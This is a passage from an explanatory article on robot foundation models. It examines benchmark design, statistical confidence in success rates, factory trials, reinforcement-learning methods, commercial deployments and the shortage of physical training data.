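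That is right about tasks the robot has already done successfully, but it is less helpful for predicting whether the robot will succeed at the next one. If success depends on having very similar tasks in the data, a robot could manage 80% of kitchen jobs and almost none of the jobs in a garage. Only the company can check for those similar tasks, since most of its recordings are private. A more informative report would give the success rate alongside a measure of how similar each task is to the closest recordings in the data.

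### Tests that expose memorised routines

Researchers can avoid the problem of private data by training policies on a public set of demonstrations and then changing the test. LIBERO, a popular collection of simulated tabletop tasks, suits this approach. Policies often score above 90% on the original tasks, but *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes such scores largely to memorisation. If a bowl always starts in the same place, a robot can succeed by repeating the demonstrated movement, without identifying the bowl or using the instruction.

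In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used two of the changes that *LIBERO-PRO* introduced. One swaps the positions of objects but keeps the instruction. The other names a different object in the instruction but keeps the scene the same. Repeating a recorded movement fails in both cases. The table shows average success rates over four groups of tasks.

| Policy | Objects swap positions | Instruction names another object | Overall |
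|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% | 11% |
| LangForce, which is trained to rely more on the instruction | 7% | 21% | 14% |
| Xu and colleagues' policy | 27% | 28% | 27% |

π0.5 sometimes found an object that had moved, but it almost never switched to a different object when the instruction changed. LangForce showed the opposite pattern. Xu and colleagues suggest that strengthening its link between words and movements made it neglect the visual details it needed when the layout changed.

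They trace the problem to an imbalance in robot data. A recording may contain hundreds of images, each with its own movement, but only one instruction, so a policy can learn to ignore the words. They therefore train the action expert first on images and movements alone, then add instructions in a second stage, when it can already generate movements. The method more than doubled π0.5's overall score, though the policy still failed in almost three-quarters of attempts.

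Xu and colleagues fine-tuned each policy on the benchmark's own demonstrations, which cover so few scenes and instructions that memorisation is an easy strategy. Their results therefore do not show that π0.5 had memorised the homes in its developers' tests. On a second simulated benchmark, with varied layouts, camera positions and instructions, π0.5 did far better, scoring 84% with familiar objects, 70% with unfamiliar ones, and 50% when both the objects and the surroundings were unfamiliar. Fine-tuning a broad model on one narrow job may therefore remove much of its flexibility.

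The World Action Agent works out each movement from the current scene instead of imitating demonstrations, so swapping two objects reduces its performance much less. It scored 75.6% on *LIBERO-PRO*, far higher than the policies that imitate demonstrations, although the two papers may not have used exactly the same tasks.

ForeWAM reached 77.6% on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the conditions of each task but keeps the goal the same. A high score is good evidence that a policy is robust to new conditions, but that policy could still put the wrong object in the basket when the instruction names a new one.

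*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) measures how far each policy's score falls below its own score under normal conditions. Suppose one policy drops from 95% to 60% when the camera moves, and another drops from 50% to 45%. The second is less sensitive to the camera, but the first still completes the task more often, so a fair comparison needs both the drop and the final score.

### Blind comparisons on real robots

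Simulated tests are cheap and repeatable, but they cover a limited range of tasks and may not match the real world. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to compare policies on real robots without a fixed list of tasks. Seven universities took part, all using the same robot set-up, DROID, which has a single Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper on a table that people can wheel to a new place.

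A comparison works as follows:

1. An evaluator asks a central server for two policies. The server picks them at random and does not reveal which they are.
2. The evaluator arranges any scene and writes any instruction.
3. The robot attempts the task with one policy and then, from closely matched starting conditions, with the other.
4. The evaluator scores the progress of each from 0 to 100, says which was better and explains why.

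Evaluators cannot favour their own policy because they don't know which one it is, and developers cannot train for the test because nobody knows the tasks in advance.

The server then has to turn hundreds of preferences into a ranking. A common method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each policy an ability θ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

If A's ability is one unit higher, A should win about 73% of the time. This assumes that all comparisons take place under the same conditions, which is untrue when evaluators choose their own tasks. Atreya and colleagues therefore also estimate how difficult each kind of task is, and how well each policy suits it. For a given kind of task, policy A has a probability q_A of succeeding and policy B a probability q_B. The chance that A clearly wins is

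q_A × (1 − q_B)

Suppose A and B succeed at an easy task 95% and 90% of the time. Only A succeeds in 9.5% of comparisons and only B in 4.5%, so most comparisons are little help in telling which is better. On a harder task, where they succeed 60% and 30% of the time, only A succeeds in 42% of comparisons and only B in 12%. The method can account for this difference without anyone labelling the tasks as easy or hard.

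After each of 612 blind comparisons, the researchers also tested the other five policies on the same task, bringing the total to 4,284 attempts. Rankings from the blind comparisons agreed with the full results better than rankings from a conventional test, which used a fixed set of 17 tasks and 44 attempts per policy. The blind comparisons had an advantage because they used the same tasks as the full results, but the finding still suggests that 17 tasks are too few to rank policies meant for any task.

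In 11% of comparisons, the evaluator's preference did not match the progress scores. Often both policies had the same score, but one had succeeded on the first try and the other only after much fumbling. A robot's owner would notice this difference, but neither success rate nor task progress would reflect it.

The seven policies tested in *RoboArena* all came from 2025 or earlier, and π0.5 was not among them. They coped well with different viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds. They were most reliable at picking things up, putting them down, pushing them, and opening or closing simple objects. They struggled with tools, cloth, precise alignment and instructions with several steps, and sometimes froze. A version of π0 that predicts FAST tokens performed best. Karl Pertsch, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine worked on both *RoboArena* and π0, so the evaluation is not wholly independent of that model's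 developers, but its blind design limits any bias.

Evaluators who choose their own tasks change the scene, the objects and the instruction all at once, so the results cannot show how much a single change, such as a new camera position, lowers a policy's performance. Tests such as LIBERO-Plus are better for measuring the effect of one change.

### Why one model can score 94% and 27%

*MolmoB0T* (2026) tested a robot on putting everyday objects, such as a spoon, a roll of tape and a mug, into a tray or a box. π0.5 succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts (27%), although it had succeeded with 94% of unfamiliar objects in its developers' drawer test. The paper's own policy, which learned from large-scale simulation, succeeded in 27 of 30 attempts.

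Both figures can be right, because they describe different versions of the model, both usually called π0.5. For the drawer test, Black and colleagues had specialised π0.5 with recordings from their own two-armed mobile robots and from other arms in people's homes. *MolmoB0T* used a version fine-tuned on the public DROID data, which came from other laboratories. That version controls a different arm, with different cameras.

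Each team also chose its own tasks and scenes. Developers generally know what their robots can do and tend to test them on that, often without intending to mislead. *MolmoB0T* also used its own tasks, and its test favoured its own policy if those tasks resembled the policy's simulated training. Even an outside test may come from a competitor of the model's developer.

*MolmoSpaces* (2026) tries to compare models more fairly, using a large set of simulated household scenes. It tests models without fine-tuning them for the benchmark, because many people will use them as released. The team checked that the DROID robot could physically perform every manipulation task. They also compared simulated and real results for picking up, opening and closing objects, since a model trained on real images might fail in simulation only because the scenes look artificial.

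The public leaderboard for *MolmoSpaces* separates models trained on data from its simulators from the rest. *TiPToP* (2026) reports results for nine tasks that involve picking up an object and often putting it somewhere, with 1,000 attempts at each. Among systems not trained on data from these simulators, TiPToP did best, succeeding in 46.1% of attempts, followed by WALL-OSS-0.5 with 41.3%. TiPToP plans its movements and learned from no robot demonstrations. Its lead came from tasks with complicated descriptions of the object or its destination.

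The best systems that had not practised in the simulator failed more than half the time at picking things up and putting them down, the kind of task robots do best. Outside results like these matter more to a buyer with a different robot, because they are closer to what a stranger will get from the released version. Developers' results mainly show what a model can do when its makers have prepared it for their own robot, so they are more useful to someone who wants to know what the method could achieve. None of these outside scores is for π0.7, which is newer and clearly better than π0.5 in its developers' tests.

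### How many attempts are enough?

Some disagreements between tests are due to chance. A robot that succeeds in 80% of its attempts could have a quite different true success rate. The table shows the range of true rates consistent with such a result, using 95% Wilson confidence intervals.

| Attempts | Successes | Plausible true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49–94% |
| 30 | 24 | 63–90% |
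| 50 | 40 | 67–89% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77–82% |

Ten attempts can distinguish a good policy from a very poor one, but not from a mediocre one. The operators who folded shirts made 30 attempts in total, so their true success rate could have been anywhere from about 63% to 90%. The range should be wider still, because each person made three attempts and a clumsy operator would tend to fail more than once. Their near-tie with π0.7 therefore shows only that the test found no clear difference. The gap between 8 and 27 successes out of 30 in *MolmoB0T* is far too large to be due to chance.

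More attempts do not make a comparison fair if the conditions favour one policy. An evaluator who knows which policy is new may lay out the shirt more carefully for it, and a camera may move between tests run on different days. Black and colleagues guarded against such changes in the setup by alternating between policies. Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models* (2025) addressed both problems with blind, randomised trials, in simulation and on real robots. It compared policies that had first learned many tasks with policies trained on a single task. The broadly trained policies were more successful overall and needed less data to learn a new task.

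Researchers also have to decide which attempts to count. Black and colleagues left out attempts they had to cancel because the robot broke down or time ran out. That is reasonable for comparing two policies, since a broken motor is not the policy's fault, but someone who bought the robot to clear the kitchen would count the breakdown as a failure.

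## How reliable are these robots at real work?

A robot that can attempt hundreds of tasks may still be too unreliable to use for any of them. If it completes each household chore half the time, its owner can't leave any chore to it.

How often a robot has to succeed depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a success saves v minutes of somebody's time, a failure costs c minutes, and p is the success rate. The robot saves time on average only if

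p × v > (1 − p) × c

which means that p has to be higher than c / (v + c).

Tying a bin bag might take a person one minute. If a robot's failed attempt leaves the bag untied and wastes 15 seconds of the owner's time, any success rate above 20% saves time. If a failed attempt splits the bag and causes ten minutes of cleaning, the robot needs a success rate above 91%. Both figures assume that nobody watches the robot work, because even a perfect robot saves no time if somebody has to stand by for every bag.

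### Gemini Robotics 2

Gemini Robotics 2, the VLA that Google DeepMind released in July 2026, was much more reliable at some tasks than at others. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* cites press reports that the model unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts, tied a bin bag in 44% and sealed a zip bag in 40%. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives more of the company's figures.

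| Task | Robot | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrew a light bulb | Apollo humanoid, five-fingered SharpaWave hands | 92% |
| Tie a bin bag | Same | 44% |
| Seal a zip bag | Same | 40% |
| Screw in a light bulb | Same | 36% |
| Use a dustpan | Same | 32% |
| Pick things up from a shelf | Apollo humanoid, Inspire hands | 76% |
| Pick things up from a table | Same | 68% |
| Pick things up from the floor | Same | 46% |
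| Pick things up and put them down | Two-armed Franka Duo, two-fingered grippers | 74% |

Removing a light bulb and installing one involve the same object and nearly the same motion, yet their success rates differ by 56 percentage points. Removal is probably easier because the thread holds the bulb in line, so the robot only has to turn it. To install a new bulb, the robot must first line it up with a socket that its own fingers partly hide. Changing a bulb requires both steps, and if they are independent, the robot would complete the whole job about a third of the time.

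Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, called true dexterity a distant goal, according to The Next Web. He added that robots learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes.

### Gemini Robotics 2.5

Google DeepMind announced the next version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on 10 November 2026. The company evaluated it on more than 200 tasks and reported success rates 30–100% higher than an earlier model's, depending on the type of task. These are relative increases, so a 100% increase could mean a rise from 20% to 40% or from 50% to 100%. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, gives the actual rates for seven tasks.

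| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

The improvement is large, with several tasks going from impossible to usually successful. But a company is likely to publish some of its biggest gains, so these seven tasks are a poor guide to the average across all 200. Google DeepMind's product page also claims "human-level dexterity", which is hard to accept when the robot folds trousers successfully only 40% of the time, a lower rate than most adults would achieve.

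All these tests took place in laboratories, as 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. The company also tested the model in two car factories.

### The Mercedes-Benz trials

Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Its job was kitting, which means gathering the parts each car needs. The robot took metal brackets from a bin of loose parts and put them in the right containers, in the order the line would use them. Gemini Robotics ER, the embodied reasoning model, kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that together they succeeded 96% of the time.

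Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the task took or the pace of the production line, according to 凤凰网. The number of attempts determines how precise the 96% figure is. If it means 48 successes out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be from 87% to 99%. If it means 4,800 out of 5,000, the range is 95.4–96.5%.

Press coverage of the trials also gives no figure for human interventions. If a worker sometimes straightened a bracket so that the robot could grasp it, the robot was less independent than the success rate suggests. It is unclear whether an attempt was one bracket or a whole container. If it was one bracket, the robot would get every bracket right in a container of ten only about two-thirds of the time.

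Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of additional training greatly improved the model's performance, and that performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real production line, 智东西 reports. The small drop is encouraging, given how badly some policies do outside their developers' laboratories. But the model reached 96% after being trained for this job, so a factory could not expect the same rate from the model as supplied.

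The project is still a proof of concept. Mercedes-Benz had been trying out Apptronik's robots in Kecskemét and Berlin for about a year when it invested in the company in March 2025, according to heise's *Humanoid robots*. Those trials show how long a factory may test humanoids before relying on them, but they used earlier technology, so they don't show how Gemini Robotics 2.5 will progress.

### Fourteen failures an hour

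A factory robot with a 96% success rate can still fail often, because it repeats its task all day. The table shows how often a robot would fail if it picked up a part every ten seconds, or 360 an hour. The real pace in the Mercedes-Benz trials may have been quite different.

| Success rate | Failures an hour | Failures in an eight-hour shift | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 29 | 230 | 2 minutes |
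| 96% | 14 | 115 | 4 minutes |
| 99% | 3.6 | 29 | 17 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 3 | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| 99.99% | 0.04 | 0.3 | 28 hours |

Whether 14 failures an hour is tolerable depends on what happens after each one. If the robot calls for help and a worker needs 30 seconds to fix the problem, the failures take up about seven minutes of the worker's time every hour, and one worker could in principle look after eight robots. If each fix takes three minutes, the failures take up more than 40 minutes, and the worker can look after only one robot, which removes most of the reason for using a robot.

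Failures that the robot doesn't detect are worse. A dropped bracket is easy to see, but a wrong bracket in the right container may go unnoticed until somebody tries to fit it to a car. A person or another machine would have to check every container to catch such mistakes. A robot with a 90% success rate that always reported its failures could therefore be more useful than one with a 96% success rate that never did.

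### Learning from the robot's own practice

A policy trained only on demonstrations gets no feedback on whether its own attempts work. Reinforcement learning can provide that feedback as the robot practises.

Physical Intelligence introduced a method of this kind, Recap, in November 2025 and used it to train π\*0.6, a version of its π0.6 model. It works as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task on its own. A person sometimes takes over to correct a mistake, and somebody records whether each attempt succeeded.
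2. A second network, called a value function, learns from these recordings to predict how far the robot is from finishing. It treats an attempt that will fail as being a very long way off.
3. Software uses these predictions to label each stretch of movement as good or bad. Human corrections always count as good.
4. The VLA trains on all the recordings, with the label as part of its input. When the robot is working, the software always supplies the "good" label.

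Suppose the value function predicts that a robot making a cup of coffee needs 200 more movements to finish. After 50 movements, an average attempt would have 150 left. If the new prediction is 120, the robot is 30 movements ahead, and those 50 movements probably get a "good" label. If the robot has spilled the grounds and the prediction is now 260, they get a "bad" label. The policy can therefore learn from failed attempts, which plain imitation would either copy or discard.

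Recap roughly halved the failure rate on a set of difficult tasks and more than doubled the number of successes per hour on some of the hardest. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. The method still needs people to judge the robot's practice attempts, make corrections and reset the scene.

Halving the failure rate is a big advance in research, but it brings robots only slightly closer to unattended factory work. In the kitting example, it would reduce failures from 14 an hour to seven. Developers would have to halve a 4% failure rate nine times to get it below one in 10,000.

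### What a perfect score can prove

RL-100, another method from 2025, starts with human demonstrations and then applies reinforcement learning, first on recorded data and then on the real robot. Its policies succeeded in all 1,000 attempts across several tasks, though this doesn't show that their failure rate is zero.

If each attempt fails with probability f, the chance that n attempts in a row all succeed is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest failure rate consistent with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

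(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 attempts, the limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. At 360 attempts an hour, that would still mean about one failure an hour. This limit covers all the tasks pooled together. The limit for any single task is higher because it had fewer attempts. For a task with 100 of the attempts, the limit is about 3%, or about 11 failures an hour.

The true failure rates may be far lower than these limits, but showing that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts would require about 30,000 attempts without a failure. That would take 83 hours at the same pace, and far longer for a task like folding laundry. A change of lighting, supplier or packaging could still invalidate the result.

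### GEN-1 and the claim of mastery

In April 2026, the American company Generalist announced GEN-1, which it called the first general-purpose model to master simple physical tasks. Generalist defines mastery as a combination of reliability, speed and the ability to improvise when something unexpected happens. The company pretrained GEN-1 on recordings of people wearing low-cost devices, then adapted it to each task with about an hour of robot data. It compared GEN-1 with its previous model, GEN-0, and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining.

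| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The company's main claim is that GEN-1 raises average success rates from 64% to 99%. Those figures match the averages for these three tasks, so the claim has a much narrower basis than it appears to. The tasks are also short and repetitive, and use the same kinds of object each time.

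Generalist also shows long runs without human intervention. The robot folded 86 T-shirts, 200 boxes and packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row. If the true success rate is 99%, a robot has only about a 13% chance of completing any given run of 200 without a failure. So the box-folding robot is either more reliable than 99%, or it was fortunate, or the company chose a good run to show. The block-packing run is much stronger evidence. At 99% reliability, a run of 1,800 would be almost impossible, so the true rate in those conditions must be well above that. (A run without intervention can still include mistakes that the robot corrected, which is fine for the user.)

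The company says that GEN-1 does not reach 99% success on every task its developers have tried, and that some jobs need higher success rates or speeds before the robot is useful. It also warns that improvisation can be a liability. A robot may save a task by reaching for a falling object or shaking a bag to settle its contents, but a customer may not want it to do either. If the bag contains glasses, for instance, shaking it could break them.

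### Speed

GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds. GEN-0 and Physical Intelligence's π0 each take roughly 34 seconds on identical boxes, and π\*0.6 took about as long on a similar one. GEN-1 also packs a phone into its case in 15.5 seconds, 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0. These are Generalist's own comparisons. The box times cover only the folding, not fetching the cardboard or putting the finished box away, so a packing station would produce fewer boxes an hour than the times suggest.

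Making a robot faster takes more than speeding up its motors, because at higher speeds friction behaves differently, camera images blur, and the policy has less time to react. Teleoperation also tends to produce slow demonstrations, partly because operators see the scene with a delay. GEN-1 became faster than its demonstrations partly by learning from its own experience.

Gemini Robotics 2.5 completes tasks 20–30% faster than the earlier model, so a robot that took five times as long as a person would still take about four times as long.

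Speed can also compensate for failures, and reliability can compensate for slowness. A robot that takes 10 seconds per part and succeeds 96% of the time handles about 346 parts correctly an hour and fails about 14 times. One that takes 30 seconds and succeeds 99.9% of the time handles about 120 an hour but fails only about once in eight hours. The first robot might suit a factory with staff nearby, while the second would be better for a warehouse that runs overnight with nobody there.

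### Working near people

When a robot works among people, dangerous failures must be far rarer than ordinary ones. A dropped bracket delays the work by a few seconds, but an arm that hits someone in the face can cause a serious injury, so a 96% success rate at avoiding people would be far too low.

Gemini Robotics 2.5 adjusts the robot's movements during a task to avoid nearby hazards. 智东西 reports that this raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people. Without the starting rates, we can't tell whether the robot is now safe enough.

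Developers can also make a robot stop when somebody comes close, as Gemini Robotics ER 2 does. Parada calls this a key requirement of the safety standards for robots that share a workspace with people. However, detection by an AI model differs from detection by a safety-rated system, which engineers have certified to have a known and very low chance of dangerous failure. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which predates ER 2, warned that its models' detection of people was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A factory can solve this by adding certified sensors that stop the robot whatever the model does.

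Stopping also has drawbacks. In a busy kitchen, a robot that halts whenever somebody comes near would spend much of its time standing still. A walking humanoid also can't cut its power as a fixed arm can, because it would fall over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect.

People may also try to misuse a robot. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Jailbreak benchmark has hundreds of prompts that disguise dangerous instructions as ordinary requests. The general model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for ER 2. As 凤凰网 notes, the higher score is for Argon, not Gemini Robotics 2.5, so a robot gets that level of protection only if Argon or a similarly resistant model screens its instructions.

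### Who uses these models commercially

Companies have begun to use robot foundation models in paid work, mostly for one job at a time. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers through a beta API, which lets their software use the models over the internet. Developers upload demonstrations, fine-tune a model on the company's computers and run it on their own robots.

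Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) names several partners and early users. Actor, which automates heavy machinery, has a wheel loader in Utah that loads material into a dump truck with nobody in the cab, as part of a commercial job. After four days of work with the API, Almond had a two-armed robot smoothing the rough edges of spacers that go into other robots of the same model. Others include CloudChef, Chef Robotics, Weave, Formic, Ultra and an unnamed dairy company.

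This variety is good evidence that developers can adapt one family of models to very different machines, but weak evidence that those machines are reliable, because the announcement gives no success or intervention rates. The partners improved their robots in much the same way. They collected demonstrations, trained a model, tested it, and used the failures to decide what to record next. Models failed, for example, when a garment was inside out or an ingredient wouldn't stay in its scoop. So the models make it cheaper to build a specialised robot, but each user still has to find and fix the failures in its own application.

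Most of these applications ran the model in the cloud, and some had trouble with their network connections. Laboratory success rates don't include this kind of failure. π0.7, for example, predicts one second of movement at a time on most of the company's robots. If a robot running a model like that lost its connection for two seconds, it would run out of movements and have to stop.

Investors are nevertheless paying a great deal for the prospect of general-purpose models. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Physical Intelligence is in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, up from $11.5 billion earlier in the year. Bloomberg's sources said that the company had no revenue yet. This is less worrying because the company was founded in 2024 and its API is still in beta, and its partners may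 be earning money from their robots.

Skild AI, a rival maker of robot-learning software, said in September that its annual run-rate revenue (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a year) had passed $100 million. The figure shows that customers are paying for the company's products now, but not how often their robots fail or whether those customers will renew their contracts.

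## Where could enough physical data come from?

Companies that adapt robot foundation models to paid jobs still record new demonstrations for each job. A general-purpose robot would have to do new jobs without new demonstrations, so its model would need to learn from a much wider range of physical work beforehand.

Training data was easier to find for language models because people had already put trillions of words on the web for other purposes. Any sentence can serve as a training example, since the model can try to predict each word from the ones before it. A robot policy needs camera images paired with the commands that moved a robot, and people rarely produce such data unless they set out to. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* explains that developers have to collect and label it in purpose-built facilities.

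People can't easily write down the missing knowledge either. In The Investor's Podcast's *TECH010* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, says he would struggle to explain in words how to tie a shoelace.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg quantified this shortage in *Science Robotics* in 2025. He credits Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence with the basic idea of measuring text and robot data in the same unit. The steps below follow his account in *Ken Goldberg* (2025), a podcast from the automation trade association A3, and use the reading speed he gave The Investor's Podcast.

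1. Take the text behind a large AI model. Goldberg's total implies about 17 trillion words.
2. Divide by an average reading speed of 238 words a minute, or 14,280 an hour. This gives 1.2 billion hours of reading.
3. Divide by the 8,766 hours in a year. Somebody who never slept would need about 137,000 years.
4. Compare this with the 10,000 hours of teleoperation that Physical Intelligence had collected, which is just over one year.

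Goldberg gives the result as 120,000 years in the podcast, apparently because he counts 10,000 hours as a year. Elsewhere he rounds it to 100,000 years. Either way, language models had about 120,000 times as many hours of data.

Robot data has grown since then. AI Engineer (2025) gives the size of Open X-Embodiment, the public collection from 2023. *Being-H0.5* (2026) combines recordings from 30 kinds of robot, some of them simulated. IBM reports on Scale AI, a data company. Goldberg reports on Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded that makes parcel-sorting machines. Generalist's recordings come from people wearing devices on their hands.

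| Collection | Hours | Years of non-stop recording |
|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | 3,800 | 0.4 |
| Physical Intelligence, for π0 | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| *Being-H0.5*, robot data | 14,000 | 1.6 |
| Scale AI, one year's collection | Over 100,000 | 11 |
| Ambi Robotics | About 193,000 | 22 |
| Generalist, for GEN-0 | 270,000 | 31 |
| Generalist, for GEN-1 | 500,000 | 57 |
| Text, at reading speed | 1.2 billion | 137,000 |

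If data from worn devices counts, the gap shrank from 120,000-fold to 2,400-fold between π0 in October 2024 and GEN-1 in April 2026. Some estimates may exclude such data. The Robot Report cites an estimate by the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners of roughly 300,000 hours for all the robot manipulation data in the world, which is less than Generalist alone has collected.

### Is an hour of robot data worth an hour of reading?

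An hour of robot recordings contains much more data than an hour of reading. The robot recordings in *Being-H0.5* contain 45.7 billion visual tokens, or about 3.3 million an hour, compared with 14,280 words for an hour of reading. If a visual token taught a model as much as a word does, the gap between robot data and text data would shrink by a factor of more than 200.

But most of those tokens are redundant, because little changes between one camera frame and the next. The blog post *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* therefore assumes that a whole frame is worth only one token of text. At ten frames a second, one robot would take about 6,300 years to match the 2 trillion tokens used to train the language model Llama 2. The post raises this to 70,000 years because no robot does something informative every second of the day.

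The post then brings the 70,000-year figure down again by assuming that a thousand robots could work at once, and that each year of robot data could be combined with ten years of simulation and ten years of human video. It divides 70,000 by 1,000, by ten and by ten again to get 0.7 years. But one year of robot data, ten of simulation and ten of video add up to 21 years of data, not 100, so the answer should be about 3.3 years. The post estimates that such a fleet would cost about a billion dollars, which a few companies could afford.

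Measuring the gap in years makes it sound worse than it is, because those are years for a single robot. The more serious uncertainty is how much a frame is worth, which nobody has measured. Goldberg calls the comparison "somewhat naive" and says he is exaggerating to make a point, but he also thinks it could be too optimistic. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he says robots will need much more data than language models did, because a language model picks one word at a time from a fixed list, while a robot has to control many joints at once.

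### Does a robot have to start from nothing?

The calculation assumes that robots must learn everything from physical data. Most robot foundation models start from a VLM or a video generator, so they already contain some information about what a fridge is and where people keep milk. They need robot data for the rest, such as how hard to pull on the door. The amount needed could be far smaller than 1.2 billion hours, but the calculation gives no way of estimating it.

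GEN-1 gives some idea of what a model can do with less data. Generalist trained it from scratch on the 500,000 hours of data from worn devices, and about an hour of robot data was then enough for it to learn each of three simple tasks. The company says its newer model, GEN-1.5, can learn a new task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration. But a model that can fold boxes may still lack most of what a home robot needs.

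One of Goldberg's examples also shows that useful abilities can arrive long before the data gap closes. In September 2025, he said no robot could change a light bulb. Ten months later, Gemini Robotics 2 could usually unscrew one and sometimes screw one in.

### Teleoperation

Teleoperation provides data in exactly the form a policy needs, but Goldberg points out that eight hours of work produces at most eight hours of data. Collecting 1.2 billion hours would take 600,000 people a year if each recorded for 2,000 hours. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, that would cost $24 billion, excluding the robots.

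Large AI companies could raise that kind of money, but finding enough different tasks for the operators would be harder. According to AI Engineer's account of a talk, one team first collected about 10,000 hours of successful recordings, covering hundreds of tasks in tens of environments. The team's work over the next six months included mobile robots, which expanded the data to hundreds of scenes.

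### Devices that people hold or wear

A person can also do the job directly while a device records the movement. Generalist uses "data hands", which *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes as wearable pincers that capture small movements and what the wearer sees. This requires no robot, so people can record in places where nobody would install one. They also move at a natural speed and feel what they touch.

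Pretraining on these recordings more than tripled GEN-0's average success rate on Generalist's three tasks, which is the best evidence for this method. GEN-1's higher score is weaker evidence that the data helped, because Generalist also changed the training methods and added reinforcement learning.

A recording from a worn device shows where the pincers went, but not which joint movements would take a particular robot's arm there. Generalist's models therefore don't learn about the robot's body until fine-tuning, when they also have to learn the task. To reduce this mismatch, the RAI Institute's *handheld robotic data collection* argues for building the hand-held gripper and the robot's gripper as a pair, with the same movements and sensors. The device can then record force as well, which matters for jobs such as assembling an engine. The person's arm and body still differ from the robot's.

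### Video of people

Bessemer estimates that the internet has roughly 1 billion hours of video, which would nearly close Goldberg's gap if a robot could learn from it as well as from its own experience. Goldberg objects that video is two-dimensional. Software has to work out how the hands moved in three dimensions and then infer the forces, which the camera did not record.

An early experiment, *RoboVQA* (2023), found that video of people could replace some robot data in training models to answer questions, though not to control robots. It trained the models on videos of long tasks and tested them on videos of robots and of people.

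| Training examples | Errors on robot videos | Errors on human videos |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 robot | 62.7% | 67.0% |
| 250,000 robot and 250,000 human | 62.4% | 53.9% |
| 125,000 robot | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| 62,000 robot and 250,000 human | 65.3% | 51.1% |

The last two rows would cost the same if a robot example cost four times as much as a human one. In both comparisons, replacing robot examples with human ones made little difference on robot videos, because the additional robot examples helped very little in this test. Quadrupling the robot data, from 125,000 to 500,000 examples, lowered the error rate by less than one point.

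Physical Intelligence tested whether learning from video of people transfers to a robot's movements. In *Emergence of human to robot transfer in vision-language-action models* (2025), Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues trained a VLA on human video together with robot data. In situations that appeared only in the human video, this nearly doubled the robot's performance, but only if the model had already learned from a wide enough range of robot data. Human video may therefore become more useful as robot data grows, and it would be a poor substitute for robot data at a company that has little of it.

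Many developers now combine robot recordings with recordings of people. *UniWAM* (2026) trains on roughly 5,000 hours of robot recordings and 5,000 hours of human hands at work. Runway relies more on video and builds its policy on a video generator. Its technology chief, Kamil Sindi, says that performance rises with the amount of video, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique* (2026). If he is right, the supply of demonstrations would matter much less, but Runway has an interest in that conclusion.

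### Simulation

A simulator can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time, without people having to pick up dropped objects. Goldberg says this has worked very well for drones and for walking robots, including ones that do backflips. He is much less hopeful about using simulation to train robots to handle objects. When somebody ties a shoelace, the lace and the fingertip both change shape as they press on each other, and engineers don't know how to simulate this accurately.

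His own work shows both the strengths and the limits of simulation. For a system called Dex-Net, his group took 10,000 digital models of objects, generated 6 million examples of grasps and added carefully chosen noise. The trained robot could take almost anything out of a bin, including visitors' car keys. When Ambi Robotics used the method in warehouses, it had trouble with bags, which the laboratory had hardly tested. If a suction cup lands on a fold in a loose plastic bag, the fold opens as the robot lifts it, air gets in and the bag drops. Ambi later trained a new model on just 1% of its warehouse data, and it picked parcels more accurately than the one trained in simulation.

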